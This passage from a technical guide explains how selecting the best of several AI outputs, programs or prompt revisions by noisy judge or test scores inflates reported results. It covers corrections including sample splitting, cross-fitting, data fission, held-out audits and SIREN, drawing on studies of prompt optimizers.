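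Only part of this difference is evaluator error. Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was poorly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests aren't designed to measure. If true quality means that the program works, those rejections shouldn't count against the patches. Maintainers rejected other patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Passing those patches was a test error under either definition of quality.

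METR's figure also doesn't measure how much best-of-n selection inflates a score, because each model submitted one patch per task. Choosing among many patches by their test results gives a wrong patch more chances to pass, so the difference could be larger for selected programs. It could also be smaller than METR found, because the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually can, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

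A developer can easily copy this design on a small scale by giving reviewers the selected program along with several programs of known quality, without saying which is which. The verdicts on the known programs show how strict the reviewers are, and the developer can allow for that when reading their verdict on the selected program.

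## Splitting the scores already collected

Fresh evidence costs more calls, tests or ratings. A developer who already has several scores for every candidate can get part of the benefit for nothing by keeping some of them out of the choice. The simplest version, sample splitting, has two steps:

1. Average some of each candidate's scores, and choose the candidate with the highest average.
2. Report the average of the winner's remaining scores.

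The average of the remaining scores is a fresh score, free of the call noise that helped the winner.

Suppose again that the evaluator in the running example makes no persistent errors, so its error variance of 100 is all call noise, and that it has scored each of the 16 candidates four times. The developer can divide the four scores in several ways:

| Scores used to choose | Winner's expected quality | Average reported score | Standard error of the reported score |
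|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 10.0 |
| 4 (no split) | 75.8 | 79.7 | – |

Every split gives a reported score that is right on average. Using more scores to choose an output finds a better one but leaves fewer scores to measure it. Using all four to choose finds the best output, but the reported score then overstates its quality by 3.9 points.

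With a test suite, the developer splits the tests instead of the calls. For example, the developer can use 25 of 50 tests to choose a program, then report the share of the other 25 that it passes. Tests that check the same function should stay in the same half, because a program that passes one of them by luck will probably pass the others by luck too.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, applied this to real benchmark results, with AI models as the candidates and benchmark tasks as the tests. They randomly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, picked the top model on one half and rescored it on the other. The top model's score on the selecting half was too high by an average of 2.38 percentage points. The inflation would be smaller on a leaderboard that uses all its tasks, at about 1.7 points if it falls with the square root of the number of tasks. The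 study treats the models' responses and the judges' scores as fixed, so it measures luck in the choice of tasks, not variation between repeated calls.

Xu and colleagues used the split mainly to check a correction that lets every task count toward the choice of model. The correction draws many smaller samples of tasks from the benchmark, picks the top model in each, and measures how far that model's score in the sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark. It then scales the average excess to the benchmark's full size and subtracts it from the leader's score. This reduced the 2.38 points to 0.73, and it lowered the score of the two tied leaders on SWE-bench Verified from 79.2% to 78.3%.

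### What a split does to the choice

Choosing with fewer scores makes picking the wrong candidate more likely. Suppose a judge's long-run averages for two candidates are 6 points apart, and its call noise variance is 40. The worse candidate wins about 9% of the time with four scores each and 17% with two, so the average loss rises from 0.5 points to 1.0. In simulated experiments with two options, *Valuing Winners* found that splitting brought the bias in the winner's estimate close to zero. But when one option was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate often had the lower mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value), because there was little bias to remove and splitting added noise.

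Choosing a candidate using only part of the scores can lead to a worse choice. A developer can avoid this by releasing the candidate that wins on all the scores and using the split only to estimate a score to report. But that estimate describes the result of choosing with fewer scores, and it may even come from a different candidate than the one released.

The held-out score is also the wrong estimate of how good the best available candidate is. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the highest average overestimates this quantity, that held-out estimates underestimate it, and that the second error can be larger. In the table above, the best of the 16 candidates has an expected quality of 77.7. The unsplit score of 79.7 is 2.0 points too high, while the two-and-two split is 3.3 points too low. In general, no method gives an unbiased estimate of the best candidate's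 quality, even when scores are normally distributed.

### Rotating the held-out score

A single split uses each score for only one purpose. Rotation, which statisticians call cross-fitting, repeats the split so that every score takes a turn at both. Suppose a judge has scored three candidates three times:

| Candidate | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 72 | 74.0 |
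| B | 75 | 78 | 70 | 74.3 |
| C | 60 | 66 | 64 | 63.3 |

The developer chooses with two calls and evaluates with the third, in three rounds:

- Calls 1 and 2 choose B, which scored 70 on call 3.
- Calls 2 and 3 choose B, which scored 75 on call 1.
- Calls 3 and 1 choose A, which scored 70 on call 2.

The estimate is the average of 70, 75 and 70, or 71.7, compared with B's overall average of 74.3. It estimates the policy value of choosing with two calls, measured by the judge's own long-run averages. It isn't an estimate for B, because one of the three scores belongs to A.

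In *Holdout Best-of-N*, Shrey Shah and Yinheng Li develop this method for LLM judges. Given K scores per candidate, their general estimator uses J of them to choose a candidate and the other K − J to evaluate it, then rotates through the K positions. The version they call Holdout uses a single score for evaluation, as in the example.

The estimate is unbiased because, in each round, the winner's held-out score is independent of the scores used to choose it. Once those scores are fixed, the winner is fixed too, and its held-out score equals, on average, the judge's long-run average for that candidate. Each round therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the winner's expected long-run average under a rule that chooses with J scores. The average of the rounds is also unbiased, even though the rounds share data.

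The estimator can also evaluate a smaller selection than the one the developer ran. With 16 candidates, there are 1,820 possible groups of four, and averaging over all of them estimates how well best-of-4 would do. The program can compute this average without trying each group. Once it has sorted the candidates by their selecting averages, the top one wins 25% of the groups, the second wins 20%, and a counting formula gives the other shares. LLM judges often give equal scores, and tied candidates have to split their shares equally. Breaking ties by position in the list would favor whichever candidates come first.

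### Why K scores cannot evaluate a K-score rule

Rotation with three calls evaluates a rule that chooses with two, but the developer would probably prefer to choose with all three. Shah and Li prove that K scores per candidate allow an exactly unbiased estimate of a rule that chooses with J scores only if J is smaller than K. This holds for any formula that has to work for every distribution of independent scores.

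The smallest case shows the idea. Suppose a judge accepts candidate A with probability p on each call and always rejects candidate B. The rule makes one call for each candidate, keeps whichever the judge accepts, and picks at random if the judge rejects both. A then wins with probability p + (1 − p)/2, and because B is worth nothing to this judge, the value of the rule is:

p × (1 + p)/2 = p/2 + p²/2

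If the developer has one recorded verdict on A, any formula gives one number for "accept" and another for "reject", so its average over repeated use is a straight line in p. The value of the rule is a curve in p, so no formula's average can match it at every p.

The same argument works for larger tables. With K accept-or-reject verdicts on A, the average of any formula is a polynomial in p of degree at most K. The value of a J-score rule contains p to the power J + 1, because J verdicts help decide whether A wins and one more factor of p gives A's worth if it does. A formula whose average equals that value therefore needs K to be at least J + 1.

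One more judge call supplies the missing information. The developer can choose the winner using all K scores, have the judge score it once more, and report the new score. For 16 candidates with three calls each, this takes 49 calls instead of 48. The new call has to be independent of the old ones and come from the same judge with the same settings.

The gap between the two rules is also often small. In the running example, where the call noise variance is 40, the judge's long-run average for the winner is 81.1 when two calls are used to choose it and 81.5 when three are. Using more scores can even make the choice worse. Shah and Li give an artificial case in which the candidates' averages are 0 and 0.5 and the noise is always +1 or −1. The expected average of the chosen candidate is 0.375 with one score per candidate and 0.344 with two.

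### The price of removing the bias

An unbiased estimate can be further from the truth than a biased one. Shah and Li compare Holdout with the raw figure, the highest average over all K scores, for normally distributed call noise with variance σ². In the worst case, the mean squared error of the best unbiased method shrinks in proportion to σ²/√K as K grows. Biased methods can achieve a rate of σ²/K, and the raw figure does. When K is large, quadrupling it therefore halves the first error and quarters the second.

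Near-ties cause the difference. Suppose A and B are equally good, and A happens to get high scores on calls 1 and 2. The score from call 2 helps A win the round that reports call 1, and the score from call 1 helps A win the round that reports call 2, so both lucky scores enter the estimate. Unlucky scores can also enter together, so the estimate is still right on average, but the errors in different rounds reinforce each other instead of canceling. With two scores each for two equal candidates, the average of the two held-out scores has a variance of 0.66σ², compared with 0.5σ² for the average of two independent scores. An interval that assumes independence is therefore too narrow, and *Valuing Winners* found that cross-fitted intervals missed the true value too often in small samples with equal options.

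Shah and Li also simulated particular cases. These are some of their mean squared errors with 16 scores per candidate, in units where the call noise variance is 1:

| Selection | Candidates' true averages | Holdout | Raw figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, from a pool of 4 | All equal | 0.0366 | 0.0391 |
| Best of 4, from a pool of 8 | All equal | 0.0452 | 0.0798 |
| Best of 8, from a pool of 8 | All equal | 0.1821 | 0.1496 |
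| Best of 8, from a pool of 8 | Two tied for best, the rest lower | 0.1181 | 0.0626 |
| Best of 8, from a pool of 8 | Each one standard deviation apart | 0.0669 | 0.0623 |

Holdout was closer in the first two rows, probably because averaging over many groups of candidates reduces its noise. The raw figure was closer in the other three, and its largest advantage was with two candidates tied for best. With the running example's call noise variance of 40, the typical errors in that case would be 2.2 points for Holdout and 1.6 for the raw figure. Averaging over 16 calls removes most of the call noise, so selection inflates the raw figure only slightly.

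The ranking changes when a developer averages results over many prompts, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. With two tied candidates and 16 scores each, the raw figure is biased upward by 0.14 standard deviations of the call noise on every such prompt. With about four or more prompts, the average of the Holdout estimates is closer to the truth than the average raw figure. Unbiased estimates are therefore most useful for estimating policy value. For a single winner, a shrunken score or one fresh call is usually better.

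Leaving more scores for evaluation also reduces the error. For two equal candidates with 16 scores each and a known noise variance, the smallest mean squared error an unbiased method can achieve is 0.109 when 15 of each candidate's scores are used for selection and 0.053 when 8 are. The second is lower than the raw figure's 0.0625.

When a rule chooses with a single score, reporting that score gives a much larger error than splitting. In a simulation with eight candidates and four scores each, Shah and Li found a typical error of 0.845 for the winning score and 0.240 for rotation, on a scale where the true averages lay between 0.2 and 0.8. Choosing with the first score and averaging the winner's other three gave 0.379. This simple split needs only 11 calls, compared with 32 for rotation, because only the winner needs extra scores. With the same number of calls, it estimated policy value more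 precisely than rotation did. Rotation therefore makes sense when a developer already has all the scores. If the scores still have to be collected, it makes more sense to score each candidate once and rescore only the winner.

### Correlated scores and persistent error

The guarantee requires a candidate's repeated scores to be independent once its long-run average is fixed. This fails if, for example, the judge runs on a server whose configuration that day happens to favor certain answers. Shah and Li simulated the problem by giving each candidate an error that all its scores in the table shared. These are the resulting biases, with eight scores per candidate:

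| Correlation between a candidate's errors | Bias of Holdout |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 0.236 |

A bias of 0.135 is large, because the candidates' true averages had a standard deviation of about 0.22. For the candidates actually chosen, the bias was larger still: at a correlation of 0.4, their held-out scores were 0.183 above their true averages. The 0.135 figure is lower because correlated errors also led to worse choices, and it is measured against the better candidates that would have been chosen using independent scores.

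Errors that shift every candidate's score equally on a given call do less harm. They don't change which candidate is chosen, and they shift the estimate by their average, which is zero if they cancel across calls.

All of Shah and Li's data were synthetic, and they did not test whether a real judge's calls meet their assumptions. They also estimate the judge's average score, not human quality, so even an exactly unbiased estimate includes all of the judge's persistent error.

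In the running example, with a persistent error variance of 60 and three calls per candidate, the winner's average score is typically 83.2. Rotation gives an average estimate of 81.1, but the expected quality of the candidates it evaluates is 73.2. Splitting removes the inflation caused by call noise but leaves the 7.9 points of inflation caused by persistent error. Similarly, splitting a test suite can't reveal faults that no test covers.

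*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case outside AI evaluation. An analyst fits a straight line to the outcomes of a treatment that can take any level from 0 to 1. The line predicts well on most new data, but it predicts the best outcome at the highest level, where the true outcome is zero. A second line fitted to separate data would have the same error, so sample splitting does not help.

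### Data fission for a single score

With only one score per candidate, there is nothing to divide. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, describe a way to split even a single number, if it has normally distributed noise of known variance:

1. For each candidate, draw an artificial error Z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance as the score's noise.
2. Choose the winner by score + τZ, where τ is a positive number set in advance.
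3. Report the winner's score − Z/τ.

With τ = 1, a candidate that scored 85 and drew an artificial error of +4 would enter the selection with a score of 89. If it won, its reported score would be 81.

The two versions have independent noise even though they come from the same score. Their covariance is the variance of the real noise minus the variance of the artificial noise, because the factors τ and 1/τ cancel. These two variances are equal, so the covariance is zero, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. Both versions are noisier than the original score. If the original noise variance is σ², the selecting version has a variance of (1 + τ²)σ² and the reported version has (1 + 1/τ²)σ². A small τ adds little noise to the selection but makes the reported score very uncertain, while a large τ does the opposite. Leiner and colleagues show that, for normal data,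 fission divides the information in the same way as ordinary splitting that uses a share 1/(1 + τ²) of the observations for selection.

In the running example, suppose the judge scores each candidate once and the developer uses τ = 1 with artificial noise of variance 40, to match the call noise:

| Method | Average reported score | Judge's long-run average for the winner | Winner's expected quality |
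|---|---|---|---|
| Report the score that won | 85.0 | 80.0 | 72.5 |
| Data fission | 78.2 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| One more call for the winner | 80.0 | 80.0 | 72.5 |

Fission gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's long-run average, but the output it selects is 1.1 points worse and its reported score has a standard error of 8.9. Scoring the winner once more with the judge also gives an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 6.3, and doesn't affect which output is selected. Fission is therefore most useful when nobody can score the winner again, for example because the scores are old human ratings or the judge model is no longer available.

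The reported score of 78.2 is still 6.8 points above the winner's quality. Both versions contain the original score with all its persistent error, and the artificial noise offsets only the call noise. The errors in the two versions have a covariance of 100 − 40 = 60, the variance of the persistent error. For a deterministic reward model, the method would add no noise and report the original score.

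A developer who knows the total error variance from a labeled sample could set the artificial noise variance to 100 instead. If the persistent errors are also normal and independent of quality, the covariance is zero and the reported score is right on average. But the winner's expected quality falls to 70.2 and the standard error rises to 14.1. With the same labels, shrinkage keeps the better winner and estimates its quality with a standard deviation of 7.1. Unlike fission, though, shrinkage requires knowing the distribution of quality.

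Most evaluators' scores also aren't normally distributed. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, point out that Leiner and colleagues give independent splits only for normal and Poisson data. Poisson data are counts of events that occur independently at a steady rate, such as the crashes found while feeding a program random inputs. A developer could split such a count by tossing a coin to assign each crash to one of two groups. For other distributions, the second part usually depends on the first, and the analyst has to allow for this after selection. Neufeld and colleagues describe independent splits from their own work for many more families of distributions. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) gives another recipe for the normal case, but it produces the same two parts apart from a known change of scale. It also needs the noise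 variance, so a developer with only one score per candidate must get the variance from somewhere else.

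## Reusing the same tests over many rounds of selection

The corrections so far deal with a single round of selection, but many systems run one round after another. In each round, they propose candidate revisions of a prompt or program, score them on a fixed set of test items called the selection set, and keep the best one if it beats the current version. The next round starts from whichever version was kept.

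A version's score depends partly on which items the selection set happens to contain. With a fixed set, this luck is persistent error, so the luck that helped the current version win also raises its score in the next comparison. Suppose the current version would get 70% of all possible items right but scores 76% on the selection set, and a revision would get 73% of all possible items right. If luck doesn't affect the revision's score, it scores 73%, looks 3 points worse and gets rejected. If luck raises the revision's score by the same 6 points, it scores 79%. The system then accepts it and measures the 3-point gain correctly, but the score it reports is still 6 points too high.

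The formula for a single round doesn't apply here, because it assumes that errors average zero before selection. Suppose all versions are equally good, and each version's score on a 16-item set has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Each round adds four revisions. A system that keeps a revision only when it scores higher always holds the highest-scoring version it has tried. After one round, that version is the highest scorer of 5, and its score is 6.5 points too high on average. After 20 rounds, it is the highest scorer of 81, and its score is about 14 points too high on average.

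### Hu and Tang's preregistered study

Hu and Tang measured this effect in complete runs, using the self-rewriting Qwen models described earlier. They wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the first run. They finished the analysis script ten minutes after that run started, when 16 of the 336 runs were complete. In three of the study's four settings, a model with 1.5 billion parameters sorted questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sorted bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) or solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In the fourth, a model with 7 billion parameters sorted the TREC questions.

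Each run began with a one-sentence instruction and lasted 20 rounds. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. Under "greedy" acceptance, the best-scoring new version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. In every setting, Hu and Tang tested greedy acceptance with 16, 64 and 256 selection items, and three stricter rules, described below, with 16 and 64. They ran each combination eight times with different random seeds. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on a further 600 items that played no part in any choice.

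These are the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points:

| Setting | Final score too high by (16 items) | Final score too high by (256 items) | True gain (16 items) | True gain (256 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 7B model, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

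The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction in error was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Larger sets also led to better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by an average of 12.5 points over a run, while true accuracy barely changed.

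The error grew over the rounds. With 16 items, the current version's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20, after subtracting the starting instruction's own error. With 64 items, the average for rounds 11 to 20 was 7.2 points. The invented example above gives similar numbers, but partly by luck, because real rewrites are not equally good. In separate runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the current version.

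When most proposals are harmful, the ones that get accepted have especially large errors. A revision that is truly worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the measurement error will still look better about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured gain will be too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Hu and Tang allowed for this when they predicted how far each accepted revision's measured gain would exceed its true gain. With 16 items, their predictions for first-round acceptances averaged 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1, although predictions for individual settings were several points off.

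The same formula overestimated the excess in later rounds. For revisions accepted against an already selected version, it predicted an excess of 9.7 points, but the observed excess was 5.2. This would be expected if the current version's lucky score makes it harder to beat, an effect Hu and Tang call "lock-in", but they did not isolate the cause. Lock-in could also cause real improvements on a lucky version to be rejected.

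A loop can avoid reusing the same tests by drawing a new selection set every round. Hu and Tang tried this in one exploratory setting with three seeds. The loops accepted 33 revisions instead of 16, a larger share of them were harmful (39% against 25%), and the average true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three seeds are too few to conclude that redrawing makes results worse, but fresh items evidently don't help much when the loop still greedily accepts revisions based on noisy scores and most proposals are bad.

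### GEPA and MIPROv2

In work separate from the preregistered study, Hu and Tang tested two widely available prompt optimizers. GEPA rewrites an instruction after examining its failures, and returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it uses throughout the run. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed pool of instructions and then searches among them using validation scores. Both optimized prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, with five runs per condition. The table compares the gain on the validation set with the gain on 600 held-out items:

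| Optimizer and task | Reported gain (16 items) | True gain (16 items) | Reported gain (256 items) | True gain (256 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The GEPA figures are for a budget of 1,000 scored answers. They describe the validation scores that GEPA uses for selection, not its published results, which come from separate test sets.

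With GEPA, the larger validation set made the reported gain much more accurate but didn't produce a better prompt, probably because a full validation pass over 256 items uses 16 times as many answers as a pass over 16, leaving fewer for search. At a budget of 2,250 answers, GEPA had collected 91 programs with the small set and only 9 with the large one. On TREC, the reported gain with 16 items had risen to 45.0 points while the true gain was still only 18.5. MIPROv2 has essentially the same pool of instructions with either set size, and the larger set nearly doubled its true gain on TREC. A small selection set can therefore be sensible for search, provided nobody reports its score as the result.

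The reported gain is even less informative when the starting prompt is already good, because there is less real improvement to find. When GEPA started from its own best program, the gain measured on 16 validation items was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gain was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

The single-round formula underestimated GEPA's error. Where the error was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the formula's prediction. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA has already used the validation set to decide which programs enter the pool, so the final choice isn't the only selection.

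### Stricter rules for accepting a revision

A developer might try to prevent the problem by demanding stronger evidence before accepting each revision. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- A McNemar test looks only at the items where exactly one of the two versions is right, and accepts the revision if it wins significantly more of them than it loses.
- Select-then-confirm chooses the best revision on half the items and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half.
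- A Bayesian gate calculates each revision's posterior mean, using a prior from a separate pilot study, and accepts the best revision only if both its posterior mean and its measured gain are positive.

None of them reliably improved the final result. With 16 items, the Bayesian gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (95% interval: 4.3 below to 0.1 above), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2. The McNemar test missed 7.4 points of true gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one, because 16 items rarely provide enough evidence to accept anything.

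In tests of single decisions on fresh items, the Bayesian gate had done better than greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted far fewer revisions (8% against 44%). Over a whole run on a fixed set, lock-in may already make greedy acceptance accept fewer revisions, so a stricter gate helps less and can block the early improvements that matter most.

#### PACE

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, is more optimistic about strict acceptance. PACE is an anytime-valid test, meaning that its error rate holds even if one checks the result after every item and stops whenever one likes. It treats the comparison as a series of bets:

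1. Start with a wealth of 1, and run the current version and the revision on the same items, one at a time.
2. Skip items that both versions get right or both get wrong.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1.5 if only the revision is right, and by 0.5 if only the current version is right.
4. Accept the revision as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

If the revision is no better, bets on it win at most half the time on average, so the expected wealth never grows. A positive quantity with an average of 1 can't exceed 20 more than 5% of the time. Ville's inequality extends this limit to a whole sequence of bets, so wealth that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

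The guarantee covers one revision at a time, so a developer who tests 100 useless revisions should still expect up to 5 false acceptances. The guarantee also requires each bet to be fair given the earlier ones. This condition may not hold when the loop has used the same items to choose the current version or to write the revision. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question. Choosing the best of several revisions before the test, as Hu and Tang's loops do, would also invalidate the 5% limit.

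In ZayxShawn's main experiment, small Qwen models solved GSM8K problems, and another language model proposed one change to their instructions per round. The selection set had 40 items, and a separate set of 120 questions showed whether each accepted revision had really helped. When the starting instruction contained a planted handicap, PACE accepted only the revision that removed it, whereas 30% to 42% of greedy acceptances brought no improvement. A simple paired test on a fixed number of items did as well as PACE. In runs where no real gain was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made less than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

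Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their exploratory runs, but not in the preregistered ones. The two papers also differ in how much there was to gain. PACE did well when the only useful revision was very large, and it can accept such a revision after as few as eight wins in a row.

Small gains are much harder to detect. Suppose a revision gets an extra 6.5% of items right but fails 3.5% that the current version got right, for a true gain of 3 points. It wins 65% of the bets. If each bet stakes 50% of the wealth, reaching 20 takes roughly 140 bets, or 1,400 items. Staking 30% would reduce this to about 660 items. PACE is therefore useful for keeping out bad revisions when the real gains are large, but on a small selection set it will reject most modest improvements.

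### Correcting the gain after the last round

If acceptance rules can't keep the final score honest, the developer has to correct it afterward. Hu and Tang compared two ways of doing this. One was empirical Bayes shrinkage, which reduced each accepted version's lead over its round's average by a factor estimated from the loop's own scores. The other was an audit, which scored the starting version and the current one on items that had never been used for selection. The table shows each estimate's average error and its root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of an error, in points:

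| Estimate of the gain | Average error (16-item loops) | Root-mean-square error (16-item loops) | Average error (256-item loops) | Root-mean-square error (256-item loops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| The same, after shrinkage | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 items | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 items | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
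| Audit with 128 items | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

Shrinkage removed most of the average error in the 16-item loops, but partly because errors in opposite directions canceled across settings. In individual settings, the average error under greedy acceptance ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Shrinkage corrected too much on TREC, where the first gains were large and real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K.

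Shrinkage estimates noise from differences between candidates in the same round, so it can't detect luck that they all share. If all four revisions keep the current version's lucky answers, this luck raises all four scores equally and doesn't change the differences between them. A correction that is right on average across many projects may therefore be wrong for a particular project.

A 64-item audit cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It required 128 extra answers, 64 from each version, compared with the 1,280 a 16-item loop uses to score its candidates. The remaining error is about as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so an audit this small is too imprecise to confirm a modest improvement, though it can reveal a badly inflated score.

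For loops with 256 selection items, the loop's own score was closer to the truth than a 64-item audit because it had much less random error, despite a small upward bias. It was also slightly more accurate than a 128-item audit. A small audit is therefore most valuable when the selection set is small too.

### SIREN

An audit scores one final version. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, instead evaluate a shortlist that remains when the search is over. Their method, SIREN, resembles the cross-fitting described earlier and works as follows:

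1. Stop the search and freeze the shortlist.
2. Score every version on it using a pool of items that the search never used.
3. Split these items at random into two halves. Use the scores on one half to give each version a weight, with higher scores earning higher weights.
4. Calculate the weighted average of the versions' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new splits (10 in the experiments), and average the results.

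SIREN calculates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary with different data. It first calculates how much each item affects the estimate, both directly and by changing the weights. It then multiplies these effects by many different sets of random numbers and measures how much the total varies from set to set. This takes little computing and doesn't require repeating the search.

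Smooth weights make the method mathematically tractable. When two versions are nearly tied, one item can change which one scores highest, but it changes a smooth weight only slightly. In simulations near such ties, the intervals' coverage fell to 89.8% with a strict choice of the winner and stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The two subjects, 11 open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets gave 176 combinations. For each subject and search method, the highest score on the shortlist averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. SIREN correctly identified whether the tuned system beat the default one in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the highest score.

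These figures favor SIREN because the reference value is SIREN's own target, the expected score of a weighted random pick from the shortlist. The highest score instead estimates the quality of the best-looking version. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average absolute error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default in 165 cases. Selection caused little error here because the shortlists had only 6 or 10 versions and the evaluation pools had over 1,000 items.

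The weights in these experiments were also nearly equal. Each was proportional to the exponential of the score divided by a temperature of 1, with scores expressed as fractions between 0 and 1. Suppose three versions have true accuracies of 70%, 60% and 50%. Their weights are then about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and SIREN's estimate is about 60.7%, close to the simple average. This is much too low for a developer who plans to release the best version. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 would raise the estimate to 68.5%, but it would also make the weights more sensitive to small differences in score, which the smoothing was supposed to prevent.

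SIREN's guarantee is also conditional on the search that produced the shortlist. It holds approximately for large evaluation pools if the shortlist is fixed and the weights are smooth. It doesn't cover new runs of the search, or a search that keeps using the evaluation scores to propose new versions.

### The reusable holdout

A developer may want to check many versions against the same hidden items while the search is still running. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout for this purpose. A program keeps the hidden items and compares each version's score on them with its score on the selection set. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the selection score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden items. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers,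 the program stops answering.

The noise prevents the search from gradually revealing which hidden items a version gets right. But on a 64-item set, one item changes the score by 1.6 points, so noise large enough to hide it would also hide most of the gains a developer cares about. The method suits holdouts with thousands of items. With fewer, it is simpler to look at the hidden items only once.

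### Keeping and spending an audit set

The necessary size depends on how many answers change between the two versions. If both versions face the same items and each answer is right or wrong, the variance per item is the share of items that exactly one version gets right, minus the square of the gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain with a two-sided test at the 5% level, one needs:

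number of items = variance per item × (2.8 ÷ gain)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Hu and Tang report variances of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per item for rewritten instructions. For a gain of 3 points, or 0.03, this gives:

| Variance per item | Items for a 95% margin of ±3 points | Items for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 130 | 260 |
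| 0.10 | 430 | 870 |
| 0.20 | 850 | 1,740 |

A developer without a variance estimate can get one by comparing the starting version with a few revisions on the selection set and counting how often exactly one of the two versions compared is right. In the middle row, scoring two versions on 870 items takes 1,740 answers, more than the 1,280 that a 16-item loop uses in its whole search. If that is too many, the developer can run a smaller audit, but should report its margin of error and not claim to have confirmed a 3-point gain.

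The procedure is then:

1. Before the first round, set aside a random sample of items from the same source as the selection set. Remove duplicates by comparing the text itself. Hu and Tang separated their items by identification number and later found 12 TREC questions whose exact text also appeared among the remaining items.
2. Keep the audit items out of the loop entirely. The model that writes revisions must not see its mistakes on them, and nobody should use them to decide when to stop.
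3. Choose the final version using the selection set alone.
4. Score the starting version and the final version on all the audit items, and report the average difference with its standard error, even if it is disappointing.
5. If the result leads to another round of changes, move the audit items to the selection set and use new ones for the next report.

When an LLM judge does the scoring, a loop can learn over many rounds to write answers that the judge overrates. The judge will overrate such answers on new audit items too, so the audit, like any fresh score, also needs an evaluator that doesn't share the judge's errors.

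A developer who expects to need three reports should set aside three audit sets at the start and open one for each report. Using a single set to choose among several final versions brings back some of the inflation from selection. Suppose five final versions are equally good, and the noise specific to each version has a variance of 0.05 per item. The best of the five audit scores will be too high by about 3.3 points on average with 64 items, and by about 0.9 points with 870.

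## Intervals and lower bounds for a selected candidate

A corrected score still needs a margin of error. Most reports use a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure whose interval contains the true value in 95% of repeated uses. If the error is normally distributed, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This works for a candidate picked in advance, but a winner's score is too high on average, so an interval centered on it is also too high on average.

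### Sixteen programs with 100 tests each

Suppose a system writes 16 programs, runs each on its own random sample of 100 tests, and keeps the one that passes the most. The winner passes 78%. Its true pass rate is the share it would pass of all the tests that the test writers might reasonably have written. A developer deciding whether to release the program mainly wants to know how low that rate could be, which calls for a one-sided lower bound:

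lower bound = score − z × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tests)
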